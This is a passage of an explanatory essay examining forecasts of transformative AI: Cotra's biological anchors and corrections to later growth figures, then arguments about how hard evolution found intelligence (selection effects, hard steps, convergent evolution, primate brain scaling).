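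The 30% came mostly from one study. Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much computation image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019 needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The requirement fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate of one halving every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on improving a benchmark, but not on improving a transformative system that doesn't exist yet. Such a system might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She acknowledged the uncertainty and wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

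Alexander argues that the error arose because matching AlexNet was an easy task by then, so researchers had already found most of the big savings. Later research found that measured progress is faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and that the difference can be a factor of ten. Cotra had expected the opposite bias.

More recent estimates for language models do fall around a factor of three a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) related training compute to time horizon for models of different sizes in two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The relationship was similar in both families, and the study used it to estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5 times a year, consistent with earlier work by Ho and colleagues (2024). Moonshot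 claimed a similar gain for its own models, saying that Kimi K3 was 2.5 times as efficient as K2, released about a year earlier.

All these estimates represent better algorithms as a multiplier on computation. If an improvement helps large models more than small ones, or helps with mathematics but not with writing, there is no single multiplier. The figure of three therefore summarizes past progress on particular measures and may not hold for whatever abilities transformative AI turns out to need.

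### Checking the growth figures

Alexander's review took its growth figures from John Crox's 2025 update of a forecasting model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. Davidson's model extended Cotra's approach by including the effect of AI systems that speed up AI research. Crox replaced several of Davidson's inputs with Epoch's measurements, which covered years after both earlier models were published.

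According to an Astral Codex Ten article, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it actually grew 10.7-fold. But the inputs the article lists for Cotra multiply to only about 2.4, and Crox puts the growth in Davidson's original model at about 2.5. The 3.6 appears to be a mistake, since the article uses the same number for the observed growth in physical computation alone. The article also gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, but Cotra's figure was 10⁴¹.

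The correction matters because a different annual growth rate can change the forecast by many years. The time needed to cross a gap is the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of the annual growth factor. In Davidson's model, six orders of magnitude separate AI that can automate 1% of work tasks from AI that can automate all of them. Crossing that gap takes about 16 years (6 ÷ 0.38) at 2.4 times a year and about 6 years (6 ÷ 1.03) at 10.7 times a year.

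| Growth in effective compute | Annual factor | Years for 6 orders of magnitude | Years for 11.5 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's inputs | 2.4 | 16 | 30 |
| The misquoted figure | 3.6 | 11 | 21 |
| Cotra's inputs with observed physical computation | 4.7 | 9 | 17 |
| Cotra's inputs with observed algorithmic progress | 5.5 | 8 | 16 |
| Both as observed | 10.7 | 6 | 11 |

The table also shows that underestimating algorithmic progress was only part of the error. Cotra's inputs for spending and hardware imply that physical computation would grow about 1.85-fold a year, but it grew 3.6-fold. Correcting that alone shortens the 30 years to 17, almost as much as correcting algorithmic progress alone. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 56% of the difference between 2.4 and 10.7. If Cotra had really assumed 3.6 instead of 2.4, algorithms would have accounted for more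 than three-quarters of the difference, so the slip makes Alexander's diagnosis look stronger than it is.

Alexander thought Cotra and Davidson were fairly close on spending and hardware prices. Part of the remaining difference in physical computation comes from longer training runs, which they ignored and his review counts separately. In Crox's figures, the cost of training runs also grew about 2.5-fold a year, compared with Cotra's 1.4.

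*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares some of Cotra's inputs with forecasts from a large tournament on existential risk. Of the inputs that could be compared, growth in spending made the biggest difference to the date for human-level AI.

The forecast would still have been wrong if it had used the original AlexNet rate without reducing it. A halving every 16 months is an increase of about 1.7 times a year, which would have raised total growth to 3.1 times a year and shortened the 30 years to 23.

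Epoch's growth figures account for only part of the shift in Davidson's model to 2030, although the review suggests they account for all of it. In Crox's calculations, they moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from Crox's judgement that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, a figure Crox admitted was hard to support with data. That judgement lowered the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, and with both changes the model gave late 2028. Crox's average across several scenarios, some of them with slower growth, was 2030.

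A growth rate of 10.7 also can't last forever. Crox expected physical computation to slow down by around 2030, because keeping up the pace would by then require each leading company to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers for a single generation of models. The 11 years in the last row of the table would end in about 2031, so they depend on the rapid growth lasting about as long as Crox thought it could.

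Other inputs were wrong in the opposite direction. Cotra's rule for training data came from research published in 2020. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that data should grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters, with roughly 20 to 30 word-fragments per parameter. For a network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, that is about 300 to 400 times as many examples as Cotra had assumed, which would raise her short-horizon median by more than two orders of magnitude if nothing else changed. One commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* argued, more optimistically, that evolution may have made brains larger than they would need to be if data were plentiful, because an animal can't easily double its experience when that means living twice as long. If so, a machine with plenty of data could match a brain while using far fewer parameters.

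### Whether brains and machines can be compared this way

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the method itself in a long response to Cotra, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He mainly objected that brains and machines use computation so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to the amount the other needs. The brain runs on about 20 watts, he noted, but nobody would have predicted that AGI would arrive once engineers could supply 20 watts to a computer.

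The objection is strongest against the evolution anchor. As Astral Codex Ten paraphrases it, scientists in a laboratory and worms eating other worms are such different ways of designing something that it makes no sense to estimate the computation one needs from the computation the other used. Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did. He gave few numbers, though he offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously.

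In his essay, a dialogue, a character who represents Open Philanthropy answers that the model already allows for better algorithms and isn't very sensitive to how fast they improve. But in the table above, tripling algorithmic efficiency every year instead of improving it by 30% cuts the time to the medium-horizon anchor roughly in half.

In Yudkowsky's later forum thread *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a commenter directly defended the comparison between brains and machines. The commenter pointed out that people had tried the same reasoning on other technologies where the answer is known, and that it had worked to some extent. If human products usually fall short of natural ones by a similar factor, the brain can be a useful guide even though it works differently. But the commenter called the evidence small and fragile, since it consisted mainly of one eight-page document.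 A convincing case would require fixing the measures in advance, adding more examples, and checking whether the gap was just as regular in 1950 or 2000. The commenter still thought the method was better than any alternative so far.

Holden Karnofsky, one of the leaders of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but argued in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the anchors were still useful for setting limits on the date. For example, Cotra gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor's computation or less would be enough, and a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's would be. Anyone confident that AI won't arrive this century has to explain why even these enormous amounts of computation wouldn't be enough, or why nobody will be able to afford them.

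Much of Yudkowsky's objection doesn't apply when the anchors are used as an upper limit, because this requires only that some method would work with that amount of computation, not that machines use computation as brains do. But an upper limit isn't evidence against early dates, so it can't support 2052 as a median. People did use the median, though. The commenter in Yudkowsky's thread agreed that if Open Philanthropy as an organization had a view in 2020, it was a median of about 30 years, but thought this had made little difference to its grants for technical research.

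Another critic, the blogger known as nostalgebraist, argued that Cotra's model was mostly an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computing, would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper, it will eventually be cheap enough for almost any anchor. Alexander didn't think this was a serious problem, but he noted that nostalgebraist had also pointed out how thin the evidence on algorithmic progress was. Two years after Cotra's report, Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argued that her range of dates was too narrow because she had used single values for important inputs such as algorithmic progress. By early 2026, the median forecast was a date so early that her model had given less than a 10% chance to that or any earlier date.

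### Whether reasoning models were a new paradigm

Yudkowsky had also predicted that some new approach would make calculations like Cotra's irrelevant, and that no adjustment for algorithmic progress could account for this. The dispute in 2026 was about whether reasoning models were such an approach. These models, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, write out long chains of working before they answer, so their ability depends on how much computation they use on each question as well as on how much went into training. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that reach a correct result.

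Alexander thought they didn't qualify. He acknowledged that the trend in time horizons had bent upwards in 2024, but thought the change was too small to matter much over twelve orders of magnitude. He wrote that, as of February 2026, the relationship between computation and performance had mostly held and progress had remained smooth enough to measure.

Critics of his review disagreed, estimating that GPT-5 had used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while each earlier model in the series had used about 100 times as much as the one before. If so, much of the recent progress came from something other than the growth in training compute that Cotra was tracking. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) offers some support for this. It suggests that GPT-5 was probably not built on a much better pretrained model (the network produced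 by the initial training on text). That would be some evidence that OpenAI expected more from reinforcement learning than from enlarging the initial training.

Defenders of Cotra's approach replied that the gains would not last. They argued that letting a model work longer on a task soon costs more than hiring a person to do it, and that developers could increase reinforcement learning very quickly at first because they started from almost none, but can't repeat that increase.

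Part of the disagreement is about what should count as algorithmic progress. If an ordinary model trained with ten times the compute could match a reasoning model, then reasoning counts as a tenfold gain in effective compute and fits into Cotra's framework. If no affordable amount of ordinary training could match it, the framework leaves out something important. Developers have not published the largest-scale comparisons that would settle this.

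Yudkowsky argued that if existing methods looked likely to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then. AI would therefore arrive early, either because deep learning worked quickly or because something replaced it. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that Yudkowsky was basically right about this, even though Alexander thinks nothing replaced deep learning.

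### Cotra's own revisions

By 2022, Cotra had already moved her forecast earlier. She gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, according to a summary of Cotra (2022). Her median had moved to about 2040 (Stein-Perlman 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*).

Cotra's main reasons were different from those Alexander later gave. She had lowered the bar for what would count as transformative, thought it more likely that training on short tasks would be enough, and had seen AI improve faster than she expected. A commenter on Alexander's review at Astral Codex Ten also noted that Cotra had listed about five changes, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Most of her revision therefore concerned how much computation was necessary, while Alexander's explanation concerned how fast it would become available. A commenter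 in Yudkowsky's thread offered another explanation, that the original model had left out the speed-up from AI systems that help with AI research before they become transformative. Davidson added this speed-up in 2023, which moved the forecast from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten. But in February 2026 Alexander thought the speed-up had barely begun, so it couldn't explain why progress had already outpaced the forecast.

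By 2026 Cotra worked at METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, and was forecasting those measurements directly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026), she wrote that her January forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisited ten other forecasts from the same January post, five months before they were due. She had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. At first she thought events had clearly proved her wrong, but on closer inspection she found the case more ambiguous.

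Newer forecasting models have kept Cotra's accounting of effective compute but no longer depend on the brain for their target. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model from the AI Futures Project that forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. This means an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version of the model used the time horizons of existing AI systems to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would require.

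## Evolution as evidence of how hard intelligence is to produce

The largest of Cotra's anchors, the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons, carried only a tenth of the weight in her forecast. It draws on an older argument that doesn't depend on a date or a numerical estimate. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes an early version by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1976 he compared AI with heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people built aircraft. He thought that the existence of several kinds of intelligent animal should likewise make people confident of building intelligence soon.

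### The argument and its premises

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, stated the argument in two premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, unless something prevents it, there will be AI before long.

By "AI" he meant a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and by "before long" he meant within centuries. A nuclear war or a decision not to build such a system could prevent it. He supported the second premise with the usual contrast between blind evolution and people who can plan. He also listed possible objections, such as that evolution might have needed a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck.

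Shulman and Bostrom divided the second premise into three claims to examine the role of luck separately. The first is that evolution's success shows that intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution to produce. The second is that if intelligence was non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers. The third is that if it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably produce it before long. Shulman and Bostrom were willing to grant the third claim.

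Inferring what engineers can do from what evolution did requires other evidence. Shulman's slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, list fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that people achieved although they are hard for evolution. Such cases suggest that engineers are often better at finding solutions, but their advantage may vary a lot between problems. Someone who believed engineers could solve any problem, including those evolution can't, wouldn't need the argument from evolution. It is most useful to people who think engineers are probably at least as good as evolution at finding solutions and want to know how good evolution is.

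Shulman and Bostrom also considered a more literal version, in which engineers run an evolutionary process on computers until it produces intelligence. This requires enough computation but no special cleverness, so the difficulty can be estimated as an amount of computation.

### How much computation evolution used

To estimate the total computation, multiply the number of nervous systems alive at one time by the computation each performs per second and by the number of seconds since nervous systems appeared. Cotra assumed an average population of 10²¹ animals, each doing as much computation as a nematode, a tiny roundworm. At about 10⁴ FLOP/s per worm, that comes to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. She rounded a billion years down to 10¹⁶ seconds, which gives a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP. To reach the 10⁴⁵ in Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review, one of these factors would have to be ten thousand times larger.

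Nematodes account for most of the total because there are so many of them. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, which is close to the figure for all nematodes. But there have been billions of people for only about two centuries. Before farming there were fewer than ten million, and they contributed at most a thousandth of the total.

It is unclear whether nematodes or insects have more neurons in total. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects has 10⁵ neurons, as a fruit fly does, for a total of 10²⁴. The 10²¹ nematodes, at about 300 neurons each, would have 3 × 10²³. But the fruit-fly figure was deliberately high, and most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons. At 3,000 each, insects would have a tenth as many neurons as nematodes.

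Shulman and Bostrom raised their total to 10²⁵ neurons to include other animals, and then estimated the computing power needed to simulate each one. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces the electrical behavior of the cell's membrane, takes 1.2 million FLOP/s, and more detailed models take up to 10,000 times as much as that. Models that represent groups of neurons together might take only about 1 FLOP/s per neuron. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer would have to run a billion times faster than real time. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that this would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, and Bostrom gave the same range in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

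The upper figure follows from these inputs, but the lower one doesn't. At 1 FLOP/s per neuron, the calculation is 10²⁵ × 1 × 10⁹, or 10³⁴ FLOP/s, a thousand times more than the published figure. Both figures are also rates that the computer would have to sustain for a year, so comparing them with Cotra's total means multiplying by the 3 × 10⁷ seconds in a year. Equivalently, one can multiply the ordinary rate by the length of evolutionary history:

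| | Cotra | Shulman and Bostrom, cheapest neurons | Shulman and Bostrom, most detailed neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive at one time | 10²¹ worm-sized animals | 10²⁵ neurons | 10²⁵ neurons |
| FLOP/s for each | 10⁴ | 1 | 10¹⁰ |
| Seconds of evolution | 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| Total FLOP | 10⁴¹ | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 3 × 10⁵¹ |

Cotra's figure is therefore close to the bottom of the corrected range. Nearly all of the range comes from disagreement about how much detail a simulated neuron needs, not from the number of animals.

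Even 10⁴¹ FLOP is about 200 trillion times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Shulman and Bostrom thought that a century of hardware progress at its usual pace would not be enough to repeat evolution in this way. But they expected engineers to need far less computation than evolution used. Natural selection doesn't aim at intelligence and often selects against it, because a larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. Much of the selection in any population is for other traits, such as resistance to parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal.

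Nobody knows how much computation an engineer could save by avoiding this waste. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Cutting 10⁴¹ FLOP by 5 orders of magnitude leaves 10³⁶, which is still far out of reach, while cutting it by 25 leaves 10¹⁶, which a single modern AI chip can perform in seconds.

The total also leaves out the compute needed to simulate the animals' environment. If the environment got as much compute as the nervous systems, each worm's world would run on 10⁴ FLOP/s, which would make it very crude. Shulman and Bostrom thought that a simple artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. If intelligence did require realistic physics, the compute needed would rise enormously. Evolving robots in the real world would avoid simulating the physics but would take millions of years.

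Evolution produced human intelligence after trying only a tiny fraction of possible genomes. Shulman and Bostrom cite Eric Baum's rough estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived, whereas the number of possible genomes as long as the human one has nearly two billion digits. There must have been a path to intelligence along which small changes kept being useful. The argument from evolution depends on whether such paths are common or Earth had one only by extraordinary luck.

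### Why success on Earth proves less than it seems to

Shulman and Bostrom imagine two possibilities. In one, most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence. In the other, only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both cases, anyone who wonders about the question will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, because otherwise they wouldn't be there to wonder. The resulting bias is called an observation selection effect.

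Shulman explains the problem by comparing intelligence with sonar. Bats and dolphins navigate by sonar, so it is reasonable to conclude that sonar isn't extremely hard to evolve. If it were, people would most likely have found themselves on a planet without it. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because nobody can find themselves on a planet where intelligence never evolved. It also fails for anything that intelligence requires, which might include the origin of life, complex cells and neurons.

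The selection effect matters a great deal when estimating the computation needed to repeat evolution. If intelligence evolves on one planet in N, an engineer who simulates planets from the beginning will need N attempts on average. With N = 1,000, the computation required rises from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP, and with N = 10¹⁰⁰⁰ the method is infeasible. Anyone who uses 10⁴¹ FLOP as an upper limit, as Karnofsky did when he defended the anchors, has to assume that Earth wasn't especially lucky.

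### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about what observers should infer from their own existence. The two best-known rules give opposite answers here, as an example shows. Suppose there are 1,000 planets with life, and all civilizations are the same size. On the "easy" theory, 500 of the planets produce a civilization, and on the "hard" theory only one does. Suppose also that we consider the two theories equally likely before taking our own existence into account.

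Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, observers should reason as if they had been picked at random from all the observers in some reference class. If that class is everyone who belongs to a civilization, then on either theory all of them live on a planet where intelligence evolved. Discovering that we do is therefore no evidence for either theory, and the probabilities stay at 50% each.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also a reason to favor theories on which more observers exist. The easy theory has 500 times as many observers, so its probability rises to 500/501, or 99.8%. We would get the same result by ignoring the selection effect and treating Earth as a planet chosen at random from the 1,000.

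An engineer needs to simulate two planets on average if the easy theory is true and 1,000 if the hard theory is true. The expected number is 501 by self-sampling alone (half of 2 plus half of 1,000) and about 4 with self-indication. At 10⁴¹ FLOP per planet, the expected computation is about 5 × 10⁴³ FLOP by self-sampling alone and 4 × 10⁴¹ FLOP with self-indication.

Shulman motivates self-indication with a radio show that flips a coin, then calls one number from the directory if it lands heads or 100 if it lands tails. If the show calls you, you should think tails 100 times as likely as heads. The example is convincing because you existed before the coin toss and might well not have received a call. People who reject self-indication can reply that nobody exists before birth as a candidate for existence, so existing isn't like being called.

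Self-indication also has consequences that many people find hard to accept. In the case of one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, it favors easy evolution so strongly that almost no evidence could outweigh it. Even if biological evidence made the hard theory a trillion trillion times more likely, Shulman and Bostrom note, a believer in self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent on the easy one. The believer must also be certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, if they gave that possibility any chance to begin with.

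Self-indication favors theories on which intelligence is common enough to produce many observers in our situation, which may still mean less than once per planetary system. It doesn't favor theories on which intelligence evolves as easily as possible. If intelligence usually appeared within a few hundred million years, few civilizations would find themselves on a planet as old as ours, and if it were very common, another civilization might have reached Earth first.

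Someone who uses only self-sampling can't learn how hard intelligence is to produce from the mere fact that humans evolved. They need other evidence, such as how long human evolution took and what animals outside the human line can do.

### Hard steps and the time they take

The physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983 that the timing of human evolution shows that human-like intelligence is rare. Humans appeared when Earth was nearly 5 billion years old, about halfway through the Sun's life of roughly 10 billion years. Carter knew of no reason why the time evolution needs to produce intelligence should be similar to the lifetime of a star. If evolution typically needed much less time, people should have found themselves on a younger planet. If it typically needed much more, intelligence would almost never appear, and the few exceptions would often come late in the time available. Carter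 thought this second possibility best explained the timing.

Carter attributed the long time that intelligence typically takes to evolve to hard steps, evolutionary transitions that each take much longer on average than the planet stays habitable. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, sets out the mathematics. If n hard steps must happen in order, and each has a small, constant chance of happening per year once the previous one is complete, the probability of completing all n by time t is proportional to tⁿ.

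Now consider only the rare planets that finish before their habitable time T runs out. On these planets, the n completion times behave like n points placed at random on a line of length T and then read from left to right. The points divide the line into n + 1 pieces, and no piece is longer on average than any other:

average gap = T/(n + 1)

The gap after the last step, between the arrival of intelligence and the end of habitability, has the same average length. The formula doesn't depend on how difficult the steps are.

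The economist Robin Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, explains this with an example about picking locks. Someone has one hour to pick five locks in sequence by trial and error. On average, the locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Almost everyone fails, but among the few who succeed, the last three locks each take roughly the same time, because success requires opening all five within the hour. This would be true even if one of those three locks normally took a million years on average.

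Carter originally assumed that Earth would stay habitable as long as the Sun burned hydrogen. With a habitable period T of 10 billion years and about half of it left, the formula gives one hard step, and he allowed for two. Later work suggested that the warming Sun will make Earth uninhabitable much sooner. If T is 5.5 billion years and 1 billion remain, then 5.5/(n + 1) = 1, so n is 4.5, or about four or five steps. Carter's revised range was 4 to 8. He preferred five, or six if life began on Mars and then reached Earth.

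These numbers are rough because individual gaps vary about as much as their average length. With n steps, the chance of having at least 1 billion years left is (4.5/5.5)ⁿ. The last column of the table shows the likelihood of humans appearing when they did, relative to the likelihood with one step, calculated as n × (4.5/5.5)ⁿ⁻¹.

| Hard steps | Average gap, billion years | Chance of at least 1 billion years left | Fit to the timing |
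|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 82% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 67% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 45% | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 37% | 2.2 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 25% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 13% | 1.6 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 2% | 0.4 |

The hypothesis that evolution required four or five hard steps predicts the timing only about twice as well as the hypothesis that it required one, and hardly better than the hypothesis that it required seven. The timing is much stronger evidence against dozens or hundreds of hard steps. That rules out one way evolution could be infeasible to repeat, which is that luck sped up progress continually throughout the history of life.

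But a few steps can make success extremely rare. If there are five steps, and each takes ten times the habitable period on average, about one planet in 12 million succeeds. Simulating whole planets until one succeeded would then take about 10⁴⁸ FLOP, or about 10⁵³ if each step takes a hundred times the habitable period. The timing in Earth's fossil record would be the same in both cases.

A simulation has no aging Sun, so an engineer could keep one simulated planet habitable until every step had happened, instead of starting again after each failure. Five steps that each take ten habitable periods on average would take 50 in total, so the simulation would need closer to 5 × 10⁴² FLOP than 10⁴⁸. This wouldn't work if evolution can get permanently stuck. Shulman and Bostrom describe how the first kind of nervous system to appear might occupy every niche and prevent a better design from evolving.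 The engineer would then have to start again from before the dead end, and we can't tell from the timing of life on Earth how often this happens.

The dates of the hard steps also matter, since engineers who already have computers don't need to evolve cells or oxygen-breathing. If the last of five hard steps was the appearance of humans, each of the other four could have happened at any time in the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that at least one of them happened in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor is about 4 × 6/4,500, or 0.5%. For the last 600 million years, which cover most of the history of nervous systems, the chance is about 44%. So the last step may well be the only hard one in the part of history that an engineer would have to repeat.

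### Crows, octopuses and elephants

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently develop the same ability, gives evidence about how hard that ability is to evolve. The selection effect doesn't bias this evidence, because human existence requires intelligence to have evolved in the human line but not in other animals such as octopuses. If one theory implies that an ability appears on only 1% of planets like ours unless observers need it, and another implies that it appears on all of them, finding it outside the human line favors the second by 100 to 1.

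The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. The line leading to crows and ravens separated from the human line about 300 million years ago. Without any training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from the human line about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number, and can recognize themselves in a mirror.

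These cases make it unlikely that evolution needed extraordinary luck to get from a simple nervous system to tool use and flexible learning. An engineer repeating that stretch probably wouldn't have to multiply the effort required to account for many failed attempts. The evidence is weaker for earlier and later periods.

All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom treat nervous systems as having evolved only once. The ancestor might also have had some less visible feature that made later intelligence possible. There is a precedent in eyes, which look very different in flies, octopuses and humans but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same controlling genes, which the common ancestor already had. Crows, elephants and humans also share some later luck, since birds and mammals both spread widely after an asteroid impact wiped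 out the large dinosaurs.

No species other than humans has reached human-level intelligence. An octopus brain, like a chess program, might work in a way that can't be extended to science and engineering. Shulman's slides therefore leave three possibilities open. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from the wormlike ancestor, there may be a hard step between crow-level and human-level intelligence, or the ancestor's nervous system may have been unusually easy to extend. In the third case, engineers could avoid needing the same early luck by copying the relevant features of animal neurons, but they would first have to know what those features are.

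No other species on Earth has matched human intelligence, but this is only weak evidence for a hard evolutionary step between crow-level and human-level intelligence. The first species to build a technological civilization tends to occupy the niche and drive out similar species, so most civilizations would be alone on their planet even if intelligence were easy to evolve.

### Did a changing planet set the pace?

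Mills, Macalady and colleagues, who study how life and Earth's surface changed together, have made the strongest recent challenge to Carter. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), they argue that humans may have appeared late because Earth was unsuitable for them until recently, and that there may have been no improbable steps.

The five most popular candidates for hard steps are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with nuclei, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The average gap between them is 0.84 billion years. Their fairly even spacing isn't strong evidence for Carter's model, although the model seems to require it. Random points would usually be less evenly spaced. With five steps, the standard deviation of the gaps should be about 85% of their average, or 0.7 billion years, but the observed figure is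 0.2 to 0.4 billion. Researchers also chose some candidates partly because their timing fitted, so the even spacing may reflect that selection.

People usually regard these steps as improbable because each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations for their apparent uniqueness. The first organisms to make a transition may have taken all the available space and resources, so that later attempts failed. Or the transition may have happened several times, but all the lineages except one died out and left no recognizable trace.

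The single-celled organism *Paulinella* shows how easily a second case can be missed. It acquired the structures it uses for photosynthesis from bacteria about 100 million years ago. Biologists had long believed that complex cells did this only once, more than a billion years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If it had lived and died out a billion years earlier, paleontologists would almost certainly not have recognized it as a second origin.

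The main explanation for the delay is a lack of oxygen. The atmosphere had almost none until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and oxygen didn't settle near its present level until about 400 million years ago. Mills and colleagues estimate that people need at least 53% to 59% of the present level to live in a place permanently, and that open fires need about 88%. Humans and their industry would therefore have been impossible for the first 91% of Earth's history.

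This changes what Carter's formula implies. If the period suitable for humans began 400 million years ago and has 1 billion years left, T is 1.4 billion years and n is 0.4, which means zero or one hard steps. The result also depends on how much time remains. Mills and colleagues cite estimates of 1.0 to 1.9 billion years, and at 1.9 billion even Carter's original approach gives only two or three hard steps.

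Carter had considered oxygen in 2007 and argued that, because living things produced it, its buildup in the atmosphere was part of evolution and might itself have been a hard step or the result of one. Mills and colleagues answer that once photosynthesis had evolved, a breathable atmosphere may have been only a matter of time. Some models of Earth's chemistry support this, but geologists still disagree about whether oxygen first rose within about 100,000 years of photosynthesis evolving or hundreds of millions of years later. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and they accept that the buildup of oxygen on a planet could turn out to be improbable.

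Who is right about oxygen matters less for the amount of computation needed to repeat evolution, because engineers can give simulated animals any atmosphere. Leaving out the years before oxygen reached its present level would shorten the simulated history of nervous systems from a billion years to 400 million, which lowers the estimate only from 10⁴¹ FLOP to 4 × 10⁴⁰. The estimate could fall much more if Mills and colleagues are right that *Homo sapiens* wasn't a hard step either, since that would remove the need for many failed attempts at the end. They point out that other animals show at least the beginnings of nearly every ability proposed as uniquely human, and that Neanderthals may have had human-like intelligence before they disappeared. But Neanderthals were so closely related to modern humans that both may have inherited this intelligence from a common ancestor, in which case Neanderthals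 aren't a second example of it evolving.

Astronomers may eventually test part of the disagreement by looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of Earth-like planets around other stars. They should rarely find it if oxygen-producing life is improbable, and may find it often if Mills and colleagues are right. We would learn a lot about the early steps from such a survey, but very little about how hard it is to get from a simple nervous system to a human one.

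## What changed between apes and humans

The evidence is much better for the last part of that route, from an ape-like ancestor to humans. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the human and chimpanzee lines separated between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. Biologists call the species on the human side of the split hominins. Researchers can't examine the common ancestor directly, so they often use living chimpanzees as a stand-in. This is only an approximation, because chimpanzees have also been evolving since the split.

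### A scaled-up primate brain

A chimpanzee's brain weighs about 400 grams and a human's about 1,500. Biologists long explained human intelligence by comparing brain size with body size. On that measure, the human brain is about seven times as large as expected for a mammal of the same body size and three times as large as expected for a primate, which makes it look exceptional.

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel challenged this view in a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013). Using the counting method that gave the figure of 86 billion neurons for the human brain, her group found that brain weight increases with neuron number at different rates in different groups of mammals. Among rodents, species with more neurons also have larger ones, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy. Among primates, neurons stay about the same size, so a brain with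 ten times as many is only 10 or 11 times as heavy. From these trends, she calculated that a rodent brain of 1.5 kilograms would have 12 billion neurons and a primate brain of that weight 93 billion. The human brain comes close to the primate figure, so she describes it as a scaled-up primate brain.

She also doubts that brain size relative to body size is a good guide to ability. Capuchin monkeys have larger brains for their bodies than gorillas do, but gorillas perform better on cognitive tests.

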